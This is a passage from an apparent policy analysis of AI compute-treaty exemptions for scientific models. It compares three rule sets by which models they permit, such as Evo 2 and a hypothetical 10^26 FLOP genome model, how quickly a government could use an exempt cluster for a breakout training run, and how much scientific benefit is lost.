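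| | Evo 2 (2.25 × 10^24 FLOP) | GraphCast (about 10^22 FLOP) | Imagined genome model (10^26 FLOP) | Time for a 10^26 FLOP breakout run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | Permitted | No exemption needed | Permitted | 29 days on 100,000 H100s |
| Set B | Permitted, using 22.5% of the quota | No exemption needed | Banned, at ten times the quota | 29 days on 100,000 H100s |
| Set C | Permitted, on up to 8,000 chips | No exemption needed | Banned | 12 months on 8,000 H100s |

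Set A permits the imagined model because it is a genome model. Its developer would want a frontier-sized cluster, since training it on 2,048 chips would take almost four years. Inspectors could check every DNA file and find nothing wrong, and the government would still have 100,000 connected chips and a practised team.

Set B stops that model, but a government could keep the same cluster to train smaller ones. Only Set C changes the breakout time. Evo 2 would fit within Set C's limits. Even at 14% utilisation, its main run would take about three months on 2,048 chips, well within a 12-month approval.

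The 12-month figure in the last row holds only if the government can't use any other chips. If it could restore fast links to 100,000 chips in its ordinary data centres within two months, it could complete the run in about three months. Set C also lets the engineers stay in practice. It would reduce the advantage of having an exempt cluster, but the treaty's other rules would have to prevent training on the remaining chips.

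The main scientific loss under Set C is the very large genome model. If the trend in EDEN's results continued, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would have about 21% lower perplexity than EDEN. A model trained with the whole 10^25 FLOP quota would have about 9% lower perplexity, so biologists would get a little under half of the predicted improvement with a tenth of the computation.
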